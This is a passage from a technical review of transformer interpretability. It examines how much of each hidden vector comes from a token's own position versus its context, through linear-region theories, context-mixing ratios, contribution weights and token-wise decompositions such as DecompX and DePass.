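Ma and Wolfinger assign this label to the entire linear region that contains $h$. One label may not fit the whole region, because the border between two vocabulary cells can run through it. In the three-unit example, suppose token A's score is the output of the first unit and token B's score is the output of the second. All three units are on at both $(2,3)$ and $(3,2)$, but B has the higher score at one point and A at the other. We therefore have to cut the regions along the final decision boundaries as well. Ma and Wolfinger do this in their appendix, using a network of 12 hidden units trained to separate three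 classes in the plane as an illustration.

Suppose we define a region by the on-off settings of all later units together with the final label. Every point in a region then maps into the same region at the next layer, and several regions can map into the same one. Montúfar and colleagues explain this merging as a kind of folding. For instance, a layer that takes the absolute value of both coordinates folds all four quadrants of the plane onto one another, so whatever later layers compute applies to all four. Following the regions forward to the vocabulary cells gives one tree per token, with the token's cell as its root. Ma and Wolfinger call this structure the *static tree*, and it depends on the model's weights, not on the prompt.

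### How context moves a vector between trees

In "The capital of France is", the hidden vector at "is" might enter a layer in a region labelled "a", meaning that without further context the model would continue with "a". Attention then adds an update that differs from the full-self-attention update, and the difference is the displacement described in the previous section. The displaced vector may lie in a region with another label, perhaps "Paris". It then continues through the same fixed network towards the "Paris" cell, unless the displacement in a later layer moves it again. Ma and Wolfinger call these jumps between trees *dynamic transport*. In late layers the displacement may leave the label unchanged, which they interpret as the model settling on its answer.

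Some of this is true by definition. A label is what the rest of the single-token network would predict, so processing the vector further through that network cannot change the label, and only a displacement can. There is never any displacement at the first position, so the label stays the same through every layer. Ma and Wolfinger plot the path of "The", the first word of the prompt, and it stays at a single point, but this is more a check on their code than evidence for their theory.

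There is also a small slip in the order of the steps. Ma and Wolfinger add the displacement to the hidden vector before it passes through the attention map $A$. The sum is exact only if the displacement comes afterwards:

$$h_i+u_i=A(h_i)+D_i$$

In the one-head example of the previous section, $A(h_i)$ is $(3,0)$ and the displacement is $(-1.03,0.3)$. Their sum is the correct result, $(1.97,0.3)$. If $W_OW_V$ halves every vector, which fits the numbers in that example, adding the displacement to $h_i$ before applying $A$ would instead give $1.5\times(0.97,0.3)$, or about $(1.46,0.45)$. The theory still holds with this correction, but the label after a displacement has to come from the network that starts at the MLP of the same layer.

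In this corrected form the decomposition is exact for any prompt, but only because the displacement is defined as whatever the fixed network leaves out. That includes the softmax, the choice of sources and the influence of the current token's own query. The theory combines all of these into one vector without explaining them.

Other fixed references would give equally exact decompositions with different trees. Suppose a model has a single head and no MLP, the hidden vector is $(2,1)$, its projected value is $(0,3)$, and the larger coordinate determines the label. With a reference self-weight of 1, the result is $(2,4)$ and the label is the second token, whereas with a self-weight of 0, the result is $(2,1)$ and the label is the first. A self-weight of 1 is the natural choice because a lone token receives it. In a long prompt, though, a head may give the current position almost no weight,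 and then neither the label nor the displacement describes an operation that the head performed.

### Smooth activation functions

The single-token theorem assumes piecewise-linear activation functions such as ReLU. Most current language models use smooth ones, mainly GELU and SwiGLU. Ma and Wolfinger replace each smooth function with a small ReLU network that imitates it. They rely on the universal approximation theorem, which says that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set as closely as one likes. The resulting network $\hat F$ stays close to the original $F$ on a dataset $\mathbb D$:

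$$\sup_{x\in\mathbb D}\|F(x)-\hat F(x)\|<\varepsilon$$

They consider this sufficient because natural language occupies only part of the input space, so the error matters only where real data lie.

SwiGLU is gated, and Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, writes its entry-by-entry product as $\mathrm{Swish}(Wx)\otimes(Zx)$. Replacing the Swish curve with straight segments would still leave a product of two linear functions, which is quadratic. A piecewise-linear approximation therefore has to approximate the multiplication too, which is possible on a bounded set but takes additional linear pieces.

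A more serious problem is that the dataset's labels may depend on hidden vectors unlike any that real prompts produce, because we label a vector midway through the model by continuing from that layer without context. A bound that holds on real text isn't guaranteed to hold for those vectors.

Such vectors may be unusual, because in ordinary use only the first position runs without context, and models treat that position differently. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the first token's hidden vector abruptly grows at one particular layer and then points in nearly the same direction whatever the input. Many models put a special beginning-of-sequence marker at the first position. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that models trained with the marker always present still form an attention sink at the first position when the marker is removed, and do so within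 the shallowest layers. A model that processes "is" entirely alone may therefore turn it into something close to a generic first-position vector. These findings don't settle whether the same happens to a vector that loses its context halfway through.

One could repair the bound by adding the context-free vectors to the dataset, or by requiring a small error on a bounded set that contains them. The universal approximation theorem allows both. But the limited range of natural language would no longer justify ignoring the rest of the space, and the approximation might need many more regions.

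Ma and Wolfinger also say that $\hat F$ is guaranteed to preserve the classification of every example in the dataset. This requires the error to be small compared with the gap between the two highest scores. An error vector of length $\varepsilon$ can change the difference between two scores by up to $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$. If "Paris" scores 10.0 and "Lyon" scores 9.9, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 is safe, but an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 could reverse the order. A finite dataset without ties has a smallest gap, so a suitable $\varepsilon$ always exists, but one has to choose it with that gap in mind. A label midway through the model needs the same check on its own gap.

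The regions of even a very accurate approximation belong to $\hat F$, not to the model, and a second approximation with the same error could divide the space quite differently. Black and colleagues note that with smooth activations the edges of the regions become curved or even blurred. But the labels need no approximation, because the top-scoring token is well defined for any network. One can find it by running the model with its own GELU or SwiGLU, as Ma and Wolfinger do with their decoding method, the Geometric Lens.

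This makes Ma and Wolfinger's approach closer to data-driven ones than they suggest. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) finds regions by fitting up to 32,000 Gaussian clusters to 100 million hidden vectors from Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-2-2B. Ma and Wolfinger object that regions of this kind are only empirical clusters without an exact geometric structure. In a pure ReLU network, the weights do determine the regions completely, but with smooth activations, Ma and Wolfinger's linear regions also depend on a dataset and a fitted approximation.

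### Normalisation

The theorem leaves out the normalisation before each attention layer and MLP. In a remark after the proof, Ma and Wolfinger acknowledge that RMSNorm isn't affine, but say it still preserves the assignment of vectors to regions because it only rescales a vector along its own direction.

The claim is correct at the final normalisation if the unembedding has no biases. Dividing the final vector by a positive number divides every score by the same number, so the top token stays the same. The claim fails in earlier layers because the residual connection bypasses the normalisation and preserves the vector's original length.

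RMSNorm maps both $(1,0)$ and $(3,0)$ to about $(1.41,0)$, so the block that follows must return the same update for both. If this update is $(0,2)$, the residual addition produces $(1,2)$ from the shorter vector and $(3,2)$ from the longer one. When the larger coordinate determines the label, the label is the second token for $(1,0)$ and the first token for $(3,0)$, even though the two vectors are identical after normalisation.

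Normalisation also bends the borders between labels. Suppose the block is a matrix that sends a normalised vector $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(0,\sqrt2\,x_1)$, which agrees with the numbers above. The border between the two labels then passes through $(1.10,-0.63)$, $(2,0)$ and $(4.10,2.37)$, which do not lie on a straight line. A single-token network with RMSNorm is therefore generally not piecewise affine, even if all its activation functions are.

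Length can also matter in trained networks without RMSNorm. Black and colleagues took an image classifier, InceptionV1, and scaled up the activations of one hidden layer without changing their direction. The predicted class for a picture of a cougar changed to cheetah. Their explanation is that scaling pushes some later units across their thresholds.

One remedy is to approximate RMSNorm, like GELU, with a piecewise-linear function on a bounded set that excludes a neighbourhood of the zero vector. Another is to record the scale from a real forward pass and treat it as a constant, as the previous section did to keep the parts adding up. Golden applies this second remedy to entire models, including versions of Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, by freezing the normalisation scales, the nonlinear factors of the activations and the attention weights. Each input token then has its own matrix, and multiplying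 each token's embedding by its matrix and summing the results gives the model's final vector with a relative error of about $10^{-6}$.

That is nearly exact, but only for the input on which Golden recorded the constants. The matrices differ for every prompt and do not reproduce the model's output even for slightly different embeddings. Freezing the constants therefore doesn't give the model linear regions like those of a ReLU network, where one affine map holds throughout each region.

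### Which claims are exact

The table compares the theorem's idealised network with the models used in practice, assuming that the displacement comes after $A$ and that $A$ uses the normalised vector wherever the model does.

| Claim | ReLU, no normalisation | Smooth activations and RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| The vector after attention is the single-token result plus a displacement | Exact | Exact |
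| Every hidden vector has a label, except at ties | Exact | Exact |
| Only a displacement can change the label | Exact, by definition | Exact, by definition |
| Vocabulary cells are convex polyhedra | Exact | Exact for the vector after the final normalisation |
| Earlier layers divide into polyhedral regions with one affine map each | Exact | Approximate, on a bounded set |
| The piecewise-linear network predicts the same top token | Exact | Only where the score gap exceeds the possible error |

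The three claims in the upper rows don't require piecewise linearity, so they would hold for a transformer with any kind of MLP. They also bear most directly on separating a token's own computation from its context. For a given layer, they let us ask which token the model would predict if the position received no further context, and whether the displacement changed that prediction. But whether a displacement changes the label depends on how close it starts to a border as well as on its length, so labels do not measure how much of an update came from the token's own position.

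## How much of each layer's update comes from the token's own position

One way to measure how much context a layer mixes in is to compare the lengths of the own-position and transported parts. Kobayashi and colleagues did this in 2021 for BERT and RoBERTa. For the same model and text, their estimates of the share of context ranged from 19% to 97%, depending on what they counted as the token's own part.

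### The context-mixing ratio

Their main measure is the actual-weight split with the residual vector $h_i$ included in the own-position part. Both parts also go through BERT's LayerNorm at its recorded scale and without its shift, written $g$ here. The *context-mixing ratio* is

$$r_i=\frac{\|g(T_i)\|}{\|g(T_i)\|+\|g(S_i+h_i)\|}$$

The ratio is 0 if a position receives nothing from elsewhere and 0.5 if the two parts are equally long. It isn't a percentage of the resulting vector's length, because the lengths of the two parts generally don't add up to the length of their sum. For example, two perpendicular parts with lengths of 4 and 1 have a ratio of 0.2, but their sum has a length of about 4.1, not 5.

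Kobayashi and colleagues studied 32 models: BERT in several sizes, 25 copies of BERT-base trained from different random seeds, and two sizes of RoBERTa. They used text from four datasets, covering Wikipedia, film reviews, news, and a mixture of ten genres. To compare their measure with earlier practice, they calculated the share of context in five ways. The simplest adds up the attention weight on other positions. The second compares the lengths of $T_i$ and $S_i$ and ignores the residual connection. The third uses attention weights but assumes that attention and the residual connection count equally. The last two use the residual vector's actual length, one with LayerNorm and one without.

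The table gives averages on Wikipedia text, except in the first column, which applies the same five counts to the earlier one-head example, where $h_i=(2,0)$, $S_i=(0.05,0)$ and $T_i=(-0.08,0.3)$. That column uses RMSNorm with a learned scale of 1 instead of LayerNorm.

| Share of context, by | Example | BERT-base | BERT-large | BERT-tiny | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 95% | 97.1% | 97.4% | 94.1% | 95.8% |
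| Length, attention only | 86% | 85.2% | 87.0% | 90.4% | 84.4% |
| Attention weight, residual assumed equal | 48% | 48.6% | 48.7% | 47.1% | 47.9% |
| Length, with residual | 13% | 22.3% | 19.1% | 37.8% | 19.6% |
| Length, with residual and normalisation | 13% | 18.8% | 14.9% | 37.3% | 16.2% |

The vectors in the example are the same in every row, so the shares differ only because of what is counted. The vector that attention adds from the other positions is about six times as long as the one it adds from the token's own position. The residual vector is more than six times as long as the vector from the other positions, so including it reduces the context's share from 86% to 13%.

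Normalisation doesn't change the ratio in the example because it divides both parts by the same number. The learned scale can change it because it multiplies each coordinate separately. If it halved the second coordinate, which holds the context word's contribution, the ratio would fall from 13% to about 8%. The learned scales in BERT-base seem to lower the ratio on average, though in RoBERTa-large normalisation only lowers it from 19.8% to 19.7%.

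All of these figures use the actual-weight split. The full-self-attention reference would give different figures even with the residual vector included. In the example, its own-position part is $(3,0)$ and its displacement has a length of about 1.07, so the ratio is 26%, twice the ratio under the actual-weight split.

Kobayashi and colleagues' results are stable within their chosen definition. BERT-base averages between 18.3% and 18.8% on all four datasets, and the 25 copies average 17.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The attention-weight count varies more, from 91.7% to 97.1%, and is lowest on the dataset with the shortest texts, where a head has fewer other positions to attend to. Individual tokens differ far more than the averages do, with the full ratio ranging from 1.3% to 61.3% in BERT-base on Wikipedia.

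### Why the residual vector is so much longer

If attention returned vectors as long as those it received, the ratio would be close to 50%. Kobayashi and colleagues offer two reasons why it is lower. The first is that the value and output matrices tend to shrink their inputs. To estimate the shrinkage, they assume that all heads have the same attention pattern, which lets them merge the heads into one map $f$. For a random input $x$ with $d$ entries,

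$$\frac{\|f(x)\|}{\|x\|}\approx\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\sigma_k^2}$$

where the singular values $\sigma_k$ are the factors by which the map stretches or shrinks $d$ perpendicular directions. The average over layers is 0.88 in BERT-base and 0.80 in BERT-large, but 1.86 in BERT-tiny, which also has the highest context-mixing ratio.

RoBERTa-base doesn't fit this explanation. Its matrices lengthen a random vector by a factor of 1.30, yet its ratio is only 16.2%, so something else must keep its attention output short. This may be the second reason Kobayashi and colleagues give, that heads put much of their weight on positions with short projected values, as they do with attention sinks. Averaging vectors that point in different directions also produces a shorter vector, whatever the matrices do.

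They suggest that the low ratio explains why other researchers could remove many heads' learned attention patterns, or replace them with uniform attention, with little loss of performance. The connection is plausible but loose. A head with uniform attention still brings in information from other positions, so these experiments show that the exact pattern often matters little, but the information brought in could still matter.

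### Differences between layers and tokens

Early layers mix in more context than late ones. The rank correlation between depth and the average ratio is −0.67 in BERT-base and −0.98 in RoBERTa-base, so the ratio falls almost steadily with depth in RoBERTa-base.

In the middle and deep layers of BERT-base, the ratio is 19–30% for the mask token, which stands in for a hidden word, compared with 15–20% for tokens overall. This makes sense because the masked position contains no word of its own, so the model must predict the word from the surrounding text.

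Common words also take in more context than rare ones in BERT-base. With words ranked so that 1 is the most frequent, the correlation between rank and ratio is −0.54. The correlation is stronger in BERT-large, at −0.71, but it disappears or reverses in the smaller versions, reaching +0.42 in BERT-mini. Kobayashi and colleagues note that this was their only main finding that did not hold across model sizes.

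These numbers may not apply to decoders, because the training task is different. BERT learns by restoring a small fraction of words that have been hidden or replaced. At most positions the correct word is already there, and the model does well by preserving it. A decoder has to predict the next token at every position, and that is rarely the same as the current token.

### What lengths leave out

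Suppose the own-position part is $(1,0)$. Transported parts of $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ all give a ratio of 50%, but the first doubles the own-position part, the second cancels it, and the third adds a perpendicular vector to it.

Kobayashi and colleagues add up the vectors brought in from other positions before measuring the length of the sum, so their ratio accounts for cancellation among those positions. Methods that score each source separately, by its attention weight times the length of its projected value, miss this cancellation. If two sources contribute $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, both get a high score, although they sum to zero.

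Direction also matters because the information attention moves in from other positions may be much the same as what the token would have contributed itself. In *Exclusive Self Attention*, Zhai (2026) examined a 1.3-billion-parameter decoder on 1,024 training sequences. Value vectors within a sequence tended to point in similar directions, and each position's attention weight on itself was fairly high. As a result, a head's output resembled the current token's own value vector, increasingly so in deeper layers.

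Suppose a token's own projected value is $(1,0)$ with a self-weight of 0.05, and the remaining weight of 0.95 goes to a position whose projected value is $(0.9,0.3)$. Leaving out the residual vector, the actual-weight split gives a context share of 95%. The update is $(0.905,0.285)$, whereas the token would have received $(1,0)$ by attending only to itself. The displacement between the two has a length of only 0.30, and comparing it with the reference update gives a context share of 23%. Almost all of the update came from the other position, but attending there changed the result only modestly. In the earlier example, the displacement was much longer than the transported part, so neither definition always gives the larger context share.

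### Contribution weights

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, take direction into account by measuring how far each source pushes the attention output along the output's own direction. For one head with output $o_i$, the *contribution weight* of source $j$ is

$$c_{ij}=\frac{o_i\cdot a_{ij}p_j}{\|o_i\|^2}=a_{ij}\times\frac{\|p_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\times\cos(o_i,p_j)$$

The three factors are the attention weight, the length of the projected value relative to the output, and the alignment between the projected value and the output. A source's contribution weight is negative if its projected value opposes the output and zero if the two are perpendicular. The contribution weights sum to 1 over the sources because the contributions sum to $o_i$. For a layer with several heads, Cunningham and Muça Cirone use the combined output of all heads, so the contribution weights sum to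 1 over heads and sources together.

In the one-head example, the output is $(-0.03,0.3)$, with a length of about 0.30:

| Source | Attention weight | Relative length | Alignment | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current position | 0.05 | 3.32 | −0.10 | −0.017 |
| Context word | 0.15 | 6.63 | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| Attention sink | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.026 |

The context word accounts for nearly all of the output, although it receives only 15% of the attention weight. The token raises the first coordinate, but the sink lowers it by more, so the token's own contribution is slightly negative when measured along the output's direction.

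To test whether these weights identify the sources that matter, Cunningham and Muça Cirone removed sources from four decoders: Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. For every head, they scored each token by its average contribution to its own position and all later ones. They then set the projected values of the highest-scoring tokens to zero in every layer, let the changes carry forward, and measured how much worse the model predicted the text. In a second test, they removed the lowest-scoring tokens instead. If the score works, the first test should make predictions much worse and the second should have little effect.

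The researchers compared four scores. The first was the attention weight alone. The second multiplied that weight by the length of the projected value, and the third also divided by the length of the layer's attention output. The fourth, the absolute contribution weight, added alignment. On a set of school mathematics problems, contribution weights gave the best results for all four models at every removal rate, and adding alignment brought the largest improvement. Contribution weights also performed well on educational web text. Their advantage was less consistent when the researchers applied one threshold to the whole network instead of one per layer.

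Low-scoring tokens were also removed in Llama-3.1-8B during multiple-choice and other question-answering tasks. The model kept its original accuracy at higher removal rates when tokens were scored by contribution weights than by the other scores.

The main tests did not remove attention sinks, because removing a sink severely damages the model and would have obscured the comparison. The results therefore concern ordinary tokens.

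Cunningham and Muça Cirone calculated how much of the variation in Llama-3.1-8B's contribution weights each factor accounts for. For tokens after the first, attention weight alone accounts for 45%. Multiplying it by relative length raises the figure to 58%, while multiplying it by alignment instead raises it to 83%. The average alignment between a projected value and the output is only about 0.01, so sources point against the output about as often as they point with it. For these tokens, attention weight seems to lose more by ignoring direction than by ignoring length.

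These results show that contribution weights rank sources well, but they don't measure the size of the own-position share, because the score averages a token's contribution to its own position with its contributions to many later ones. Contribution weights can also be misleading when read as percentages. If one source contributes $(1,0)$ and another $(-0.9,0)$, the output is $(0.1,0)$, and the two weights are 10 and −9.

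Another limitation is that the weights cover only the attention output, without the residual vector. We can apply the same formula to the vector after the residual addition, which is $(1.97,0.3)$ in the example. The own-position part, $(2.05,0)$, then gets a weight of 1.017, and the transported part gets −0.017, whereas the transported part's weight within the attention output was slightly above 1. The context word still supplies the whole second coordinate, but the vector now points mostly along the first, so the formula gives little weight to a contribution in a new direction.

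### What the MLP does to the mixture

An MLP brings in nothing from other positions, but it can change the balance of what attention has already brought in. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, using 11 masked language models and two small decoders, GPT-2 and OPT. They split the activation function's output using integrated gradients with a zero baseline.

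For a single unit, this rule has a simple form. If the unit's input is a sum $z=\sum_j z_j$ and its activation function $\phi$ is zero at zero, then source $j$ receives

$$z_j\int_0^1\phi'(tz)\,dt=\frac{z_j}{z}\,\phi(z)$$

Each source gets a share of the output in proportion to its share of the input. For GELU, source $j$'s share is $z_j\Phi(z)$, the same result as holding the gate $\Phi(z)$ fixed.

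With this rule, Kobayashi and colleagues made a table for each layer showing how much each input position contributes to each output position. They compared the tables before and after a component by rank correlation and defined the change as 1 minus the correlation. Averaged over layers, the MLP changed the tables by 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2. The changes were largest in the third and ninth to eleventh layers of BERT-base and in the early layers of GPT-2. The MLPs tended to strengthen connections between pieces of the same word or words that form a fixed expression.

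Most of this effect disappears within the layer or at the start of the next one. The residual connection adds back a vector more than twice as long as the MLP's output in most layers. The next normalisation shrinks a few coordinates in which the MLP's output is unusually large. Much of the MLP's effect comes from these coordinates. Ignoring the 1% of coordinates with the smallest learned scales reduced the change due to the MLP from 0.21 to 0.09 in BERT-base and from 0.15 to 0.02 in GPT-2.

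The correlation measures how much the MLP reorders contributions, but it barely depends on whether the MLP increases the token's own share. In a text of 122 tokens, the average length in the Wikipedia data, fewer than 1% of the entries in BERT's table connect a position with itself, so the MLP could double all of those entries without changing the correlation much.

The gated MLPs of current models are harder to split. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) passes each head's contribution through the MLP of a LLaMA model using the normalisation scale and gate values recorded in the real run. The method treats the gate only to a first approximation, so the separate results do not add up exactly to the MLP's output.

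### Do the parts add up to the whole layer?

Ideally, separate measurements of attention and the MLP would combine into a correct description of the layer. *LIG* tests this on BERT-base with 1,700 sentences. It sums its head-by-head products to get each source token's share of the layer's output, then measures how far this list of shares is from the one it calculates directly for the whole layer.

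The answer depends on where the integrated gradients start. If every position starts with a copy of the receiving token's own vector, the average distance is 0.214, about the same as moving 15 percentage points from one token's share to another's. If every position starts with the zero vector in the whole-layer calculation, the best distance is 0.769, equivalent to moving 54 points. *LIG* warns against ranking these distances against each other, because changing the starting point also changes the reference list.

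We can't learn anything about the token's own share from the closer agreement. When every position starts as a copy of the receiving token, neither that token's own vector nor the residual vector changes along the path, so the token's own contribution is zero by construction. When the path starts from zero instead, the residual vector grows along with the other inputs in the whole-layer calculation, but the head-by-head calculation holds it at its final value. Much of the disagreement between the two calculations may therefore come from the residual connection, which is the largest piece of the own-position part.

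*LIG* also estimates the token's own missing contribution. One version multiplies the other tokens' total contribution by $a_{ii}/(1-a_{ii})$. Another takes the proportions from the calculation that starts from zero. When the whole-layer reference includes this second kind of estimate, the best distance is 0.784. So the two accounts agree well on how the contribution is divided among the other tokens, but not once the token itself is included.

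### Measurements in decoders

No one seems to have published the context-mixing ratio for each layer of a current decoder. The averages of 15% to 37% are for BERT and RoBERTa. Some recent studies of decoders measure something similar, but they divide the update differently.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the lengths of the attention and MLP outputs relative to the residual vector in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten school mathematics problems. The relative lengths stay fairly steady through the first half of the network, drop sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and rise again only in the last few layers. This resembles the decline in BERT, but the causes probably differ. In a decoder that normalises before attention, the residual vector grows with depth, so an update of the same length becomes smaller relative to it.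 BERT normalises the vector after each addition, which prevents this growth.

The direction of the updates changes at about the same depth. In the first layer, the updates are nearly perpendicular to the residual vector, which Csordás and colleagues interpret as the layer gathering information from neighbouring tokens. After a brief phase of reinforcement, the updates in most layers of the first half point partly against the residual vector, and from the middle onwards they mostly reinforce it. The researchers note that a layer could write new features while also erasing or strengthening old ones, and this measure would not reveal the new ones.

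They also skipped individual layers at earlier positions only and measured the effect at later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had almost no effect, except for some layers at the very top. Most late layers therefore seem to work on the prediction at the current position and write little that other positions use. The lengths can't confirm this, because they are measured on attention's whole output, which combines the transported part with the self-weight term.

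Comparing attention with the MLP gives another rough estimate. According to *Process then Retrieve* (2026), attention accounts for 40–60% of the update to text tokens in most layers of PaliGemma, a model that processes images and text, and the MLP accounts for the rest. Attention's share is larger in Qwen2. If everything the MLP adds counts as own-position computation, about half of a typical PaliGemma update is own-position, even before counting the self-weights. This estimate leaves out the residual vector, so it isn't comparable with the 18.8% for BERT-base.

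Even if context contributes a small share of each layer's update, it can add up to a large share of the total. In GPT-2 Medium, *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) separates the original token embedding, which has a length of about 3.1, from a contextual part. The contextual part grows from 6.3 at layer 1 to 9.7 at layer 23, or from about 67% to 76% of the two parts' combined length. It partly opposes the embedding, with a cosine of about −0.35. But the contextual part appears to be everything the network has added since the embedding, including what the MLPs computed from the token alone.

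## Tracing a hidden vector back through all layers to the input tokens

Each layer takes the previous layer's mixture as its input, so to measure how much of a late hidden vector comes from the current token, we have to trace that mixture through the whole network.

### How small shares compound

Suppose that 15% of each layer's output at a position comes from other positions, and that none of the token's own material ever comes back from them. After three layers, the token's own share is

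$$0.85^3\approx 0.61$$

If a position takes 15% from other positions in every layer and none of its own material comes back, 61% of that material remains after three layers and 14% after 12. In a decoder, none can come back because earlier positions never receive anything from later ones. In BERT, some can, so if two positions each take 15% from the other in every layer, about 67% of each position's own material remains after three layers.

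The general version of this calculation is called rollout. It puts each layer's shares in a matrix, with one row per receiving position and one column per source, and multiplies the matrices of all layers together. Abnar and Zuidema introduced it in 2020 for attention weights, assuming that attention and the residual connection count equally. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz et al., 2022) replaced the attention weights with shares based on vector lengths.

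If we apply the simple rule to BERT-base's average context-mixing ratio of 18.8%, the token's own share falls to 29% after six layers and 8% after twelve. I would not put much weight on those figures.

The rollout rule treats each contribution as a single number, but layers act on vectors. Suppose that after one layer the own part is $(0.85,0)$ and the context part is $(0,0.15)$. The next layer brings in nothing from other positions, but it halves the first coordinate and triples the second. The parts become $(0.425,0)$ and $(0,0.45)$, so the own share drops to 49%, while rollout would leave it at 85%. A layer can also erase material from context, which raises the own share. In *DecompX*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023) criticize rollout, including their own earlier use of it, because reducing a vector to one number per layer loses information that later layers depend on.

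*GlobEnc* shows how much the product can depend on which components are included. It compares rollout with a gradient-based ranking of the input tokens, using BERT-base fine-tuned to detect sentiment. With lengths that include the residual vector, the average rank correlation was 0.73. Adding only the first normalisation, as in the calculation behind the 18.8% figure, changed it to −0.21. Adding the second normalisation as well brought it to 0.77. The gradient ranking isn't ground truth either, but rollout can hardly support a figure like 8% when adding or removing one component changes the sign of the correlation.

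### One component per input token

The alternative is to keep the vectors. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, write the hidden vector at position $i$ as a sum with one component for each input token $k$, plus a separate vector for biases:

$$h_i=\sum_{k\le i}h_{i\leftarrow k}+b_i$$

The method first runs the model normally and records its attention weights, normalisation scales and MLP slopes. It then sends each component through the layers separately. Before the first layer, $h_{i\leftarrow i}$ is the token's embedding and every other component is zero.

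The first normalisation divides every component by the same recorded scale, as in the single-layer split, and gives $\hat h_{i\leftarrow k}$. Attention then mixes positions but keeps the label $k$:

$$u_{i\leftarrow k}=\sum_{\text{heads}}\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,W_OW_V\,\hat h_{j\leftarrow k}$$

The residual connection adds $u_{i\leftarrow k}$ to $h_{i\leftarrow k}$. A second normalisation, handled like the first, comes next, followed by the MLP. Oh and Schuler replace the activation function of each MLP unit with its tangent line at the recorded input, multiply every component by the slope of that line, and put the intercept in the bias vector. After the last layer, the unembedding turns each component into its own list of vocabulary scores.

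The label $k$ separates a token from its position, which the single-layer splits can't do. Take only "capital", "France" and "is", in a model of two layers with one head each, no MLP and no normalisation. Let $W_OW_V$ halve every vector. In both layers, "France" gives 0.6 of its attention to itself and 0.4 to "capital", while "is" gives 0.5 to itself and 0.5 to "France". The vector at "is" then contains these multiples of the three embeddings:

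| Input token | Before layer 1 | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "is" | 1 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| "France" | 0 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| "capital" | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The token "is" never attends to "capital", but in layer 2 it receives some information from "capital" through the vector at "France". The vector at "is" also already contains some information from "France" that layer 1 put there. A split of layer 2 alone would count that as own-position information.

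The multiples of "is" make up 83% of the total after one layer and 69% (83% squared) after two, so they follow the compounding rule here. This holds only because the head halves every direction equally and nothing cancels.

### Exact sums, different shares

Three other methods use the same basic procedure. *DecompX* applies it to BERT-type encoders. *DePass* applies it to decoders and can also start from a middle layer, with components for attention heads, MLP units or chosen directions instead of tokens. In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden gets the components from one matrix per input token, as in his earlier work. He finds each matrix by differentiating the output with respect to the token's embedding while treating the recorded quantities as constants, and calls the result the *detached Jacobian*.

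All four methods fix the attention weights and normalisation scales. They differ mainly in the MLP:

| Method | How it divides an MLP unit's output | Biases | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and Schuler | Slope of the tangent line | Separate term | OPT-125M |
| Modarressi and colleagues, *DecompX* | Slope of the line from the origin to the unit's recorded point | Shared among tokens by size and alignment | BERT-type encoders |
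| *DePass* | Softmax over each component's input to the unit | No term in its equations | Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen2 |
| Golden | Nonlinear factor held constant | Method assumes there are none | Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and others |

The sum is exact in every row. Golden found a relative error below $10^{-13}$ at double precision in models of up to 14 billion parameters. The error of about $10^{-6}$ that he reported earlier therefore seems to come from limited arithmetic precision rather than from the method.

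An exact sum doesn't guarantee meaningful shares, however. The open ReLU unit from the earlier example receives −2.05 from the token's own position and 3.08 from context, so it outputs 1.03. Three of the rules assign −2.05 to the own part. The softmax in *DePass* assigns it about 0.006, because softmax shares are always positive, even for a component that lowers an active unit's output.

The softmax also gives credit to components that add nothing to the unit's input, because their score is zero and $e^0=1$. If one token supplies the entire input of 1.03 and nine others supply nothing, the printed formula gives the first token 24% of the output and divides the other 76% equally among the nine. The ten shares still add up to 1.03. This matters a good deal for the own-token share, because over many layers the rule could spread credit away from the token that supplied the input.

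### What the components predict

These studies mostly use the components to rank tokens by their importance for a prediction. They do not use them to plot the current token's share against depth.

Oh and Schuler subtract one token's component from the final scores and measure how far the log probability of the actual next word falls. On news and other text, this measure correlated only weakly with attention weights and with gradient norms. The correlation with attention weights was highest in the first layer, where each position's vector still comes from a single token. In a regression, the strongest predictor of a context word's importance was how often it occurs with the next word, followed by grammatical dependencies and references to the same entity.

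*DePass* tested its rankings by masking tokens. On factual prompts and sentences that call for a particular name, masking its top-ranked tokens in Llama-2-13b lowered the probability of the right answer more than masking those chosen by gradients or attention weights. When *DePass* kept only each method's top-ranked tokens, the methods did about equally well. In a prompt about an artist who lives in Berlin, with "Germany" as the answer, "capital" scored 5.27, "Berlin" 3.48 and "artist" 1.14.

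Another *DePass* experiment compares tracing information back to input tokens with classifying the hidden vector at each position. The researchers put false information in a prompt and trained a linear classifier to recognise untruthful hidden vectors. One method masked the positions whose vectors were classified as untruthful. *DePass* traced the untruthful direction back to the input tokens and masked those. On factual completions, the false information lowered Llama-2-7b's accuracy from 57.5% to 10.2%. Masking by position raised it to 25.7%, and masking by traced token raised it to 43.1%. This fits the idea that a vector at one position often contains information from another token. But on multiple-choice questions, masking by position worked better than masking by traced token for both smaller Qwen2 models, with accuracies of 60.1% against 51.9% for one and 68.4% against 64.9% for the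 other.

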